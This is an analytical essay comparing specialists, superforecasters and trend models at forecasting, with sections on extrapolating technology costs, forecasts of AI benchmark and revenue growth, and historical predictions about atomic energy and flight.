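The best-known evidence for that comparison is a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius. Apparently drawing on a leak, he wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret intercepts. Many people have repeated this as a finding that amateurs with an internet connection beat the CIA.

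They usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament, and colleagues. It compares forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The analysts traded contracts on an internal prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the group's probability. On the Good Judgment side, a large pool of regular volunteers and a much smaller number of superforecasters entered their probabilities directly. An algorithm then combined these forecasts, giving more weight to people with better past accuracy, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles, and pushed the result toward 0% or 100%.

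This last step, called extremizing, can improve a score without anyone knowing more. A simple version raises the odds to a power:

Adjusted odds = (original odds)ᵃ, with a greater than 1

Suppose a group's combined forecast is 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. With a = 2, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. This adjustment makes sense if the members hold different evidence, because together they have reason to be more confident than each is alone. If such events happen 90% of the time, the original forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.1125 and the adjusted ones 0.09, a 20% improvement. If they happen only 75% of the time, the adjustment makes the score worse.

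The size of the Good Judgment Project's lead depended heavily on the method of pooling:

| Good Judgment forecasts | Compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm, applied to direct forecasts | 34.7% more accurate |
| Prediction market | About 10% more accurate, not statistically significant |
| Simple average of direct forecasts | Notably less accurate |

Leech and Yagudin conclude that the algorithm explains part of the 34.7% gap, and that the analysts might have closed much of it if someone had combined their forecasts the same way. The researchers who chose the algorithm did so after seeing how about 20 algorithms had performed, although they said that several others came within 2% of it. The 10% figure is from Leech and Yagudin's later article for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023).

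Leech and Yagudin at first described the winning side as superforecasters, but corrected this after a commenter objected. In Good Judgment's reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agreed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters and that the company has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They acknowledged that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They also said that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he may have had other figures.

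Their remaining argument is indirect. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the algorithm's. The same algorithm had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before, so a superforecaster market would plausibly have beaten them too. But the two results come from different years and questions, and failing to find a difference between the market and the algorithm doesn't show that they were equally accurate.

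Even a fair win over the analysts would have been weak evidence of how well specialists forecast. Christian Ruhl pointed out in response to Leech and Yagudin that the questions covered the whole world, while intelligence analysts usually specialize. An analyst who studied the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been betting on the price of the ruble. Analysts could choose their questions, but no public data show whether they kept to their own subjects.

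Inside information has sometimes been decisive, as in IFP's example of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. US intelligence was warning of a notable risk by early December 2021, but Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February. On February 18, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. This is a single case, chosen because the forecasters did badly, but it resembles the situation in AI when a company has unpublished results.

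A better test of domain experts comes from infectious disease. The forecasting company Hypermind tracked forecasts on 217 questions by experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both. According to IFP, the experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the experts' average, and experts with forecasting experience were the most accurate. Knowing the subject and knowing how to forecast therefore seem to have helped separately on these questions. The experts had volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than a typical epidemiologist. Leech and Yagudin suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability.

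### Expertise in the exact subject

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a larger test, with more detail on the specialists' areas of expertise. Teams of scientists predicted 12 monthly measures of American society, such as life satisfaction, support for the two main parties and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams made forecasts for the coming year. Six months later, 120 teams, including some from the first round, took part in a second. In the first round, 802 members of the public also made forecasts, using the same historical data.

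The score compares a team's errors with the normal movement of the data:

Scaled error = average forecast error / average month-to-month change in the past data

If life satisfaction usually moves by 0.1 points a month and a team misses by 0.3 points on average, its scaled error is 3. In the first round, the scientists' average scaled error was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures. This standard is harsh because the past data came almost entirely from before the pandemic, while the forecasts covered its first year. Simple rules are a fairer comparison because the pandemic disrupted their forecasts too. Grossmann and colleagues used the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past) and a straight-line trend. The scientists beat all three on one measure in the first round and on five in the second. They beat the public on four of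 the 12 measures.

Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the measure they were forecasting, or had taken part in forecasting tournaments before. Both effects were small, explaining about 0.7% and 1% of the variation in accuracy, respectively. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. About half of the teams used no data and relied on theory or intuition. In the first round, their forecasts were no better than the public's, while forecasts that used the data were more accurate than the public's.

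Years of training in social science gave these teams almost no advantage over members of the public who had looked at the same charts, while experience in forecasting tournaments did help, which supports the case for generalists. Supporters of specialists can reply that most comparisons of "experts" with the public are badly designed. A psychologist who studies happiness is an expert on life satisfaction but not on support for the Republican Party, and averaging their accuracy on both questions hides what they know. When Grossmann and colleagues looked at expertise in the exact subject, it predicted accuracy.

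Both sides are reading the data correctly, but neither result is strong. The teams chose which measures to forecast, so those with publications on a topic may have worked harder on it. Tetlock found no advantage for area specialists, but his study could easily have missed an effect of under 1%, or narrow expertise may help more with a measurable trend than with political events. The closest parallel in AI is a survey that counts everyone who publishes at a machine-learning conference as an expert on every question. If robotics researchers know more about robots than their colleagues do, the survey will mostly fail to detect it.

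In the tournaments, accuracy in the first round predicted accuracy in the second on 11 of the 12 measures, but only modestly. Just one of the first round's top teams was among the second round's winners. Teams that returned and revised their forecasts after one round of feedback did no better than 34 new teams.

### Whether the skill transfers to technology

A skill that persists from one set of geopolitical questions to the next may still not extend to technology. Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen within months, such as a leader resigning, a treaty being signed or a war starting. Usually it does not, so a forecaster can learn to expect little change. Suppose 10 of every 100 such events happen, and a forecaster gives each a 10% chance. The Brier score is 0.09, which looks excellent. If the same forecaster keeps saying 10% for a fast-changing technology where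 40 of every 100 events happen, the score rises to 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

A good forecaster would be less mechanical. The project's training first teaches people to find a suitable reference class, so someone who applied it would look up how often similar technical goals had been met on time. Habits such as frequent updating and averaging should also transfer to technology questions. Advice about power and institutions may help with a question about regulation, but it will not help predict how well a new training method will work. Only scored technology forecasts can show whether the general habits make up for missing technical knowledge.

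Few such forecasts cover long periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found that many were too imprecise to judge. Writing new questions is also difficult, because they must be neither too hard nor too easy. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) gives naming the US president 25 years ahead as an example of a question that is too hard, and whether Pakistan or Ireland was more likely to build nuclear weapons as one that is too easy. The paper suggests asking about subjects that change slowly, such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons.

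In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997, with horizons of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The nuclear question is closer to technology forecasting, because a country needs reactors or enrichment plants to build a bomb, and specialists know which countries have them. The result suggests that specialists do better over long periods when the outcome depends on visible technical preparations. But it covers only two subjects, and the spread of nuclear weapons is as much political as technical.

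In *PNAS* in October 2026, a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published an analysis of a much larger dataset, 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, including forecasts about technology. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the platforms consistently underestimated the probability of election events and overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations.

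On these platforms' technology questions, the crowd expected more change than occurred, so a superforecaster's habit of expecting little change would have helped. The crowd's error may partly reflect the choice of questions, since people like to ask about dramatic possibilities such as a breakthrough or an early product launch. The pattern may not hold for AI, where XPT forecasters expected less progress on the Mathematical Olympiad than occurred. The platforms are also open to everyone, so their combined forecasts cannot show whether specialists or generalists caused the error.

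A reputation as a top forecaster doesn't guarantee good forecasts on technology questions either. In Foretell, a Georgetown University research center's tournament on technology and security, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team. Leech and Yagudin think there is a 40% chance that expertise brings significant returns in complex fields such as machine learning. They argue that to predict how a model's abilities will change as it grows, a forecaster first has to understand the research on that relationship. They suggest finding competent machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, then selecting the best of them by their scores.

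## Skill at extrapolating trends

Some technology forecasts require little more than trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and continuing it. Simple rules of this kind did at least as well as Tetlock's political experts and the individual forecasters in the XPT. A forecaster may have a doctorate in a technology or a good record on geopolitical questions and still use the method badly.

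### The steps

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has five decisions to make:

1. **The measure.** It should mean the same thing throughout the period. The price of a watt of solar capacity does, but the price of a television does not, because televisions have improved so much.
2. **The scale.** On an ordinary scale, equal distances are equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they are equal percentages, so a price that falls 10% every year makes a straight line.
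3. **The starting point.** Older data give a longer record, but conditions may have changed since.
4. **The curve.** Besides a straight line on either scale, a common choice is an S-curve, which levels off near a limit.
5. **The error range.** The forecaster can estimate it by making the same kind of forecast from earlier dates and seeing how far off it would have been.

The price of solar modules shows how much the third decision can matter. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The price fell by an average of 12.7% a year over that period, but the average since 1980 has been about 10%. If the price kept falling from its 2013 level, it would reach $0.08 in 2030 at the first rate and $0.14 at the second.

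### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

Cost in year t = (cost in year 0) × e^(−rt)

The rate r varies widely between technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and the cost of American milk by about 2%.

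Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying airplane production, replaces time with experience. If x is the total number of units ever produced, and x₀ is the total at the start, then

Cost at x = (cost at x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Each doubling of production therefore cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), called the experience rate or learning rate. This rate also depends on the time period. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives a learning rate for silicon solar modules of 25% over 40 years but 32% for 2006 to 2020. After five more doublings, a $100 module would cost $24 at the lower rate and $15 at the higher one.

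The two laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law describes the real cause, a government can make a technology cheaper by paying people to install it. If costs simply fall with time, it might as well wait. But past data can hardly tell the laws apart, because production itself tends to grow exponentially. If x grows at a rate g, Wright's law becomes

Cost in year t = (cost in year 0) × e^(−bgt)

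which is Moore's law with r = bg. For example, a technology with a 25% learning rate (b = 0.415) whose cumulative production grows 27% a year (g = 0.24) gets about 10% cheaper every year under either law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used hindcasting, which means fitting the curve only to data from before a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws, so knowing how erratic a technology's costs have been is more useful than choosing the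 best law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when either Wright's or Moore's law gives too high a forecast, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

### How errors grow with distance

Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 0.025 a year. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The range widens from a factor of two in each direction for 2020 to a factor of about five for 2030.

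Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the error. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, and the forecaster also has to estimate the average from limited data. If the forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

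in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates at long distances. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock:

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 16 past changes |
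|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

For solar modules, a typical yearly shock is about 15%. A ten-year forecast based on 16 past changes is therefore typically off by 4.3 × 0.15 = 0.65 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.9.

When Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts, errors grew with how far ahead the forecast was, much as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They then estimated only about a 5% chance that the price of solar modules in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

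The method uses no information about how any of the technologies work. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that every technology has its own history, but they find that long-term trends are consistent enough to forecast without it. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power, because the full record did not show significant improvement. A forecaster at an earlier date would not have known which ones to remove, so their results look somewhat better than a real forecaster could expect.

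### Energy specialists against trend models

None of this shows whether specialists would have done better. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared specialists' forecasts with those from four statistical models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The specialists' forecasts came from expert elicitations, structured surveys that ask people who know a technology for probabilities. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. All the forecasts were for costs in 2019, from starting dates up to ten years earlier.

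Each method gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost about nine times out of ten. The trend models' ranges contained it much more often than the specialists' ranges did. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the actual cost, and in a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the models' ranges were generally wider than the specialists'. But width does not explain the whole difference, because the models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

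Both approaches underestimated progress, with median forecasts higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors have a common cause, and the six technologies provide less evidence than six independent tests would. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warn against concluding that models do better in most cases.

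The study also included no generalist forecasters. It supports giving weight to trends when forecasting energy costs, but a superforecaster who ignored the trend might have done worse than the specialists.

*Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, by Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, reports forecasts made in 2015 by 163 of the world's leading wind experts. These included a low-cost case that the experts thought had only a 10% chance of proving too high. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) compares the forecasts with costs up to 2019 and 2020, and finds that even the low-cost case was too high. Trend extrapolation would also have done poorly, because the learning rate for onshore wind over those five years was 35% to 46%, two to four times its long-term average. Almost every forecast from around 2015 missed the fall in costs.

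In a 2020 repeat of the survey, 140 experts forecast future costs about half as high as experts had predicted five years earlier. Their forecasts for onshore wind were close to what the long-term learning rate would imply.

Some specialists may know the trend and still hesitate to forecast it. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Trend models aren't subject to this pressure, and an anonymous survey with a proper scoring rule would reduce it for experts.

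### A worked example from AI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, reports that the best score at the end of 2024 was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December and 24% afterward. At the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. Suppose a forecaster then expected 2026 to bring as much progress as 2025 had.

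The simplest method is to add the same number of percentage points again. But this can produce scores above 100%, so forecasters often convert a score p to log-odds first:

Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds have no upper limit, and they always convert back to a score between 0% and 100%. A score of 40.7% has log-odds of −0.38, 24% has −1.15 and 2% has −3.89.

| Start | Scale | Change during 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
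|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Percentage points | 40.7 − 2.0 = 38.7 | 40.7 + 38.7 = 79% |
| 2% | Log-odds | −0.38 + 3.89 = 3.51 | −0.38 + 3.51 = 3.13, or 96% |
| 24% | Percentage points | 40.7 − 24.0 = 16.7 | 40.7 + 16.7 = 57% |
| 24% | Log-odds | −0.38 + 1.15 = 0.77 | −0.38 + 0.77 = 0.39, or 60% |

The starting point affects the forecast more than the choice of curve does. Starting at 2% instead of 24% raises the forecast by 22 percentage points on a straight line and by 36 percentage points when the trend is extended on the log-odds scale. Switching between the two curves changes the forecast by about 16 points when the start is 2% and by less than three when it is 24%.

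Both starting points date from the last few months of 2024. A forecaster who sees o3's jump as part of a normal year's progress, which 2026 should repeat, would start from 2%, while one who sees it as a one-time event would start from 24%. Longer records have the same problem. Farmer and Lafond estimate a trend by dividing the total change by the number of years, so the estimate depends only on the first and last data points, and an unusual first year affects the whole forecast.

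The score reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Three of the four forecasts had therefore proved too low months before the forecast date, and the 96% forecast was close. But the benchmark changed along the way, so this result does not show that 2% was the right starting point. As systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* explains, the scores below 2% came from an early set of 119 problems and o3's from a set of 180. Then, in June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, as its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records. The 94% came three months later, so it is almost certainly a score on the corrected version.

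Nobody knows exactly how much the corrections raised scores. Some of the errors may have been harmless, but if a fifth of the old problems had wrong official answers, a score of 40.7% would have meant solving 51% of the others. Even Epoch AI, which ran the benchmark, misjudged how common errors were. When it earlier estimated how much of FrontierMath was within reach, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious.

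Scores also depend on who runs the test. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems when OpenAI tested it with a prompt to use a programming tool, but 11% when Epoch AI tested it. A forecaster who measured a trend from one group's score to another group's later score would mistake part of the difference for progress.

### Who can do this well

The writer Benjamin Todd made formal forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel from August 2025, including one of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI passed that level by the end of 2025. Todd gives two reasons for the errors. The first was uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led to forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slow one. Todd also misread logarithmic growth. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, so Todd expected the same step from 10% to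 reach about 12%, but on a logarithmic curve it reaches 20%.

Todd's correction works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 18%, or from 60% to 75%. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes and was forecasting more accurately.

Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1970s and call it exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people growing series of numbers and asked them to continue each one by intuition. In some cases two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth first did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities. But in 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that warning Americans about the bias made their estimates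 of the coronavirus's spread more realistic.

These experiments tested intuition, and using a calculator removes the bias. Technical training should therefore help when it leads people to do the calculation, but help much less when they answer a survey in a hurry. Machine-learning researchers have an advantage because they often plot a model's errors against computing power on logarithmic axes. But economists and statisticians are also trained to fit trends, and the Good Judgment Project's short course for its volunteers recommended simple models.

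The tendency to read exponential change as a straight line cannot explain why energy specialists underestimated progress, because it makes forecasts of falling costs too optimistic. Suppose a price drops from $100 to $90 in the first year. Someone who expects it to keep falling by $10 a year will forecast a price of zero after ten years, whereas a steady 10% annual fall would leave it at $35. The trend models, which don't make this mistake, were also too pessimistic.

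In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, 73% of the 421 forecasters claimed professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The forecasters did worse on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Based on Epoch AI's reading of their explanations, many seem to have argued that the problems were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. On another benchmark, a few people forecast scores above the theoretical maximum, apparently without checking what it was.

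Their revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date, but more because respondents underestimated growth. The survey gave the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that a more current total would have been about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold from that starting point.

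### When a trend breaks

The main argument for specialists is that a trend alone doesn't show when it will end. Moore's law, for example, has slowed. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the number of components on a chip at first doubled every year and later every two years. Anyone who extrapolated the early rate for ten years just as the slower one took over would have forecast a number 32 times too high, since a decade of growth multiplies the number by 1,024 at the early rate and by 32 at the later one.

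A long trend can also be less uniform than it looks. *The real cost of sequencing* describes computing's steady progress as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation. Each innovation eventually stops delivering gains, and the trend continues only if another takes over in time. An engineer may know whether a successor is ready, which the curve doesn't show. The chip industry also used Moore's law to plan its research, so the trend held partly because companies invested to maintain it. People who know about those investments might see a slowdown coming.

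Specialists do not always recognize a break in a trend, however. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond. Costs had been rising, and a forecaster who assumed they would keep rising would probably have avoided part of that error. Specialists did better on solar power. When its cost rose in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, industry experts expected the rise to be temporary, and by 2013 prices had fallen sharply again. But a forecaster who trusted the long-term trend would have predicted the same, and specialists improve on that kind of forecast only when they depart from the trend and turn out to be right.

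Extrapolation can require technical knowledge, especially for new technologies. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts of electrolyzer costs can differ considerably even at the same learning rate. They depend on whether the forecaster assumes that experience in one region lowers costs in others, and on whether learning occurs jointly or separately for different parts of the system. Someone who can fit curves but has never worked with electrolyzers has little basis for choosing between these assumptions. CMCC notes that specialists are often the only source of forecasts when a technology is too new to have much of a cost history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* similarly notes that experience curves need more deployment data than a novel technology can provide.

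Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion and trend models side by side. Researchers could measure what specialists and generalists each add by showing both groups the same trend forecast, letting them adjust it, and scoring the adjustments. If specialists can tell when a trend is about to break, their adjustments should improve the forecast most around those breaks, which may happen only a few times a decade.

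## Knowledge of earlier technological change

Trend extrapolation relies on one technology's past, but forecasters can also learn from the past of other technologies. They may have to when the technology in question is too new to have a trend. The simplest way is to use the other technologies as a reference class. For example, four of the 40 breakthroughs MIT Technology Review predicted became big sellers, so a forecaster could start from a 10% chance that a technology on a similar new list will become one.

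Forecasters also benefit from knowing how long technologies usually take to get from an idea or a demonstration to ordinary use. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, note that major American weapons programs commonly take about two decades from concept to first operation, and that the science behind them can take another ten years or more. Forecasters should also know how often technologies fail to make steady progress, as about a fifth did in Farmer and Lafond's original data. That share might surprise someone familiar only with computer chips and solar panels.

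These are all frequencies, and they include the cases in which nothing happened, which anecdotes leave out. Someone who has read that eminent scientists dismissed airplanes and atomic power knows that such dismissals can be wrong, but not whether they are wrong one time in three or one time in a thousand. In his 2019 review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments about its feasibility consist of anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing forecasts that failed badly.

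### Atomic energy in 1933

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and led much of the early work on splitting it. In September 1933 he reviewed this work at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in Nature signed "A. F.", he warned that hopes of getting power from splitting the nucleus were "the merest moonshine".

His reasoning was sound for the methods he knew. A proton fired at a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but most protons released none. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that fired protons with 0.7 million electronvolts of energy at lithium and other elements. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts, so one proton in 25 had to split a nucleus for the process to release as much energy as the protons carried, but fewer than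 one in a million did.

As Europhysics News (2011) points out, Rutherford was right about a single reaction, but a chain reaction changes the result. Leo Szilard thought of one that autumn. If some element absorbed one neutron and emitted two, each could set off another reaction, and after 67 doublings there would be more than 10²⁰ neutrons. Szilard was also a specialist. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had a doctorate in physics from Berlin, having first studied engineering. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction*, however, credits the idea to an exchange between disciplines. Szilard did not know which element would work. His 1934 patent application relied partly on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had observed, so physicists had good reason to doubt it.

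More technical knowledge would have helped Rutherford, but nobody yet knew about fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that physicists had been causing fission in the laboratory since 1934 but did not recognize it until December 1938. After the news came out, three other physicists independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. A reactor first generated electricity in 1951, 18 years after Rutherford's speech. In 1933, Rutherford could have improved his forecast only by limiting it to known methods. The history of his field gave him a reason to do so, since James Chadwick had discovered the neutron just the year before.

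Other physicists had been more hopeful. The New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921) quotes the physicist O. W. Richardson telling the same association that atomic energy would be an "illimitable supply of power" if people could intensify and control it. His statement can't be scored as a forecast because it was conditional, though it sounds like foresight now.

### Powered flight in 1901

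In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb expected the first successful one to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

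The geometry is correct, but lift also depends on speed:

Lift = constant × wing area × speed²

With four times the wing area and eight times the weight, the larger machine has to fly √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. This takes more engine power per kilogram, so size really is a disadvantage. But Newcomb could not have worked out from this argument how large is too large without measurements of real wings and engines.

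He also pictured the wing as a stiff sheet of metal, whereas Orville and Wilbur Wright stretched cloth over a braced wooden frame. He wrote that a machine would fall "like a wounded bird" if its engine stopped, although Otto Lilienthal had made many glides without an engine in the 1890s. The Wrights made their first powered flights in December 1903. After a pilot flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American remarked that the airplane had required no new force or material.

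Technical knowledge would have helped in this case, and the people building gliders already had much of it. Newcomb was an astronomer and therefore an outsider in aeronautics, though writers often present him as an expert who got his own subject wrong. The Wrights are harder to classify as outsiders or domain experts, because they were bicycle makers without university degrees but were testing their second glider by 1901. They were also too pessimistic. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years.

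### A specialist who was right and an outsider who was wrong

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted in Electronics magazine that the number of components on the most economical chips would keep doubling every year for ten years. That would take it from about 60 to 65,000 in 1975, and the actual number came within about a factor of two. Anyone could have extrapolated the trend from his few data points, but Moore's technical knowledge also let him explain why neither heat nor manufacturing defects would stop it.

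H. G. Wells, a novelist who had studied biology, badly underestimated submarines in his 1901 book *Anticipations*, writing that he could not imagine one doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. The US Navy had bought a working submarine the year before, so a naval engineer could have corrected him. German submarines later sank thousands of ships in the First World War. But in the same book Wells expected a successful airplane before 1950, a much better forecast than Newcomb's. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports a count in which about 80% of the book's dozens of predictions were at least partly right.

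### Clarke's remark

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed Newcomb's error in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and drew a general rule from such cases. Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. Newcomb was 66 in 1901 and Rutherford was 62 in 1933. Rutherford's own work had earlier been doubted by an older scientist. *Atomic Transmutation* recounts that Lord Kelvin, then in his eighties, read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still did not believe that atoms could change from one element into another.

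To test Clarke's rule, researchers would have to collect statements by prominent scientists above a fixed age that something in their own field will or will not be possible by a stated date. If the rule is right, then, say, more than 90% of the "possible" statements should come true and more than half of the "impossible" ones should turn out false. The researchers would also need statements by younger scientists to check whether the result depends on age.

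The rule is almost bound to look true when forecasts have no deadline. A later invention can confirm a claim that something is possible or refute a claim that it is impossible, but no amount of waiting can prove that it is impossible. People also forget most of the correct dismissals, such as scientists' many rejections of perpetual-motion machines.

### Why famous cases cannot settle the comparison

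A fair test would count every forecast, including the dull ones, and group them by who made them and whether they were right. In the invented example below, 100 specialists and 100 outsiders answer the same question, and writers later quote 20% of the specialists' errors but only 5% of the outsiders'.

| | Right | Wrong | Wrong and still quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| Outsiders | 40 | 60 | 3 |

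The outsiders made twice as many errors, but a book of famous mistakes would include twice as many by specialists. Comparing the groups requires the four numbers in the first two columns, and the historical cases provide none of them. Even in a full table, a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast would count the same, so a Brier score would be better when the forecasters gave probabilities.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the study closest to this test. It compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. People predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technological changes themselves. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. This is the best historical evidence against specialists having an advantage, but the forecasters chose their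 own questions. If specialists tended to choose harder ones, they could have been more skilled and still had the same share of correct predictions.

### Scoring old forecasts

Later reviews have mostly compared subjects and methods rather than forecasters. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations, ranging from lasers to medicine, that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Kahn was a military strategist and a founder of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Eight judges with backgrounds in various sciences rated each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate. This was fairly strict, since seven ratings of 2 and one of 4 would average 2.25.

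About 45 of the 100 forecasts came true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, leans toward reading that figure as the share they expected to come true, which would make them very overconfident. A forecaster who gave each innovation a 92.5% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%.

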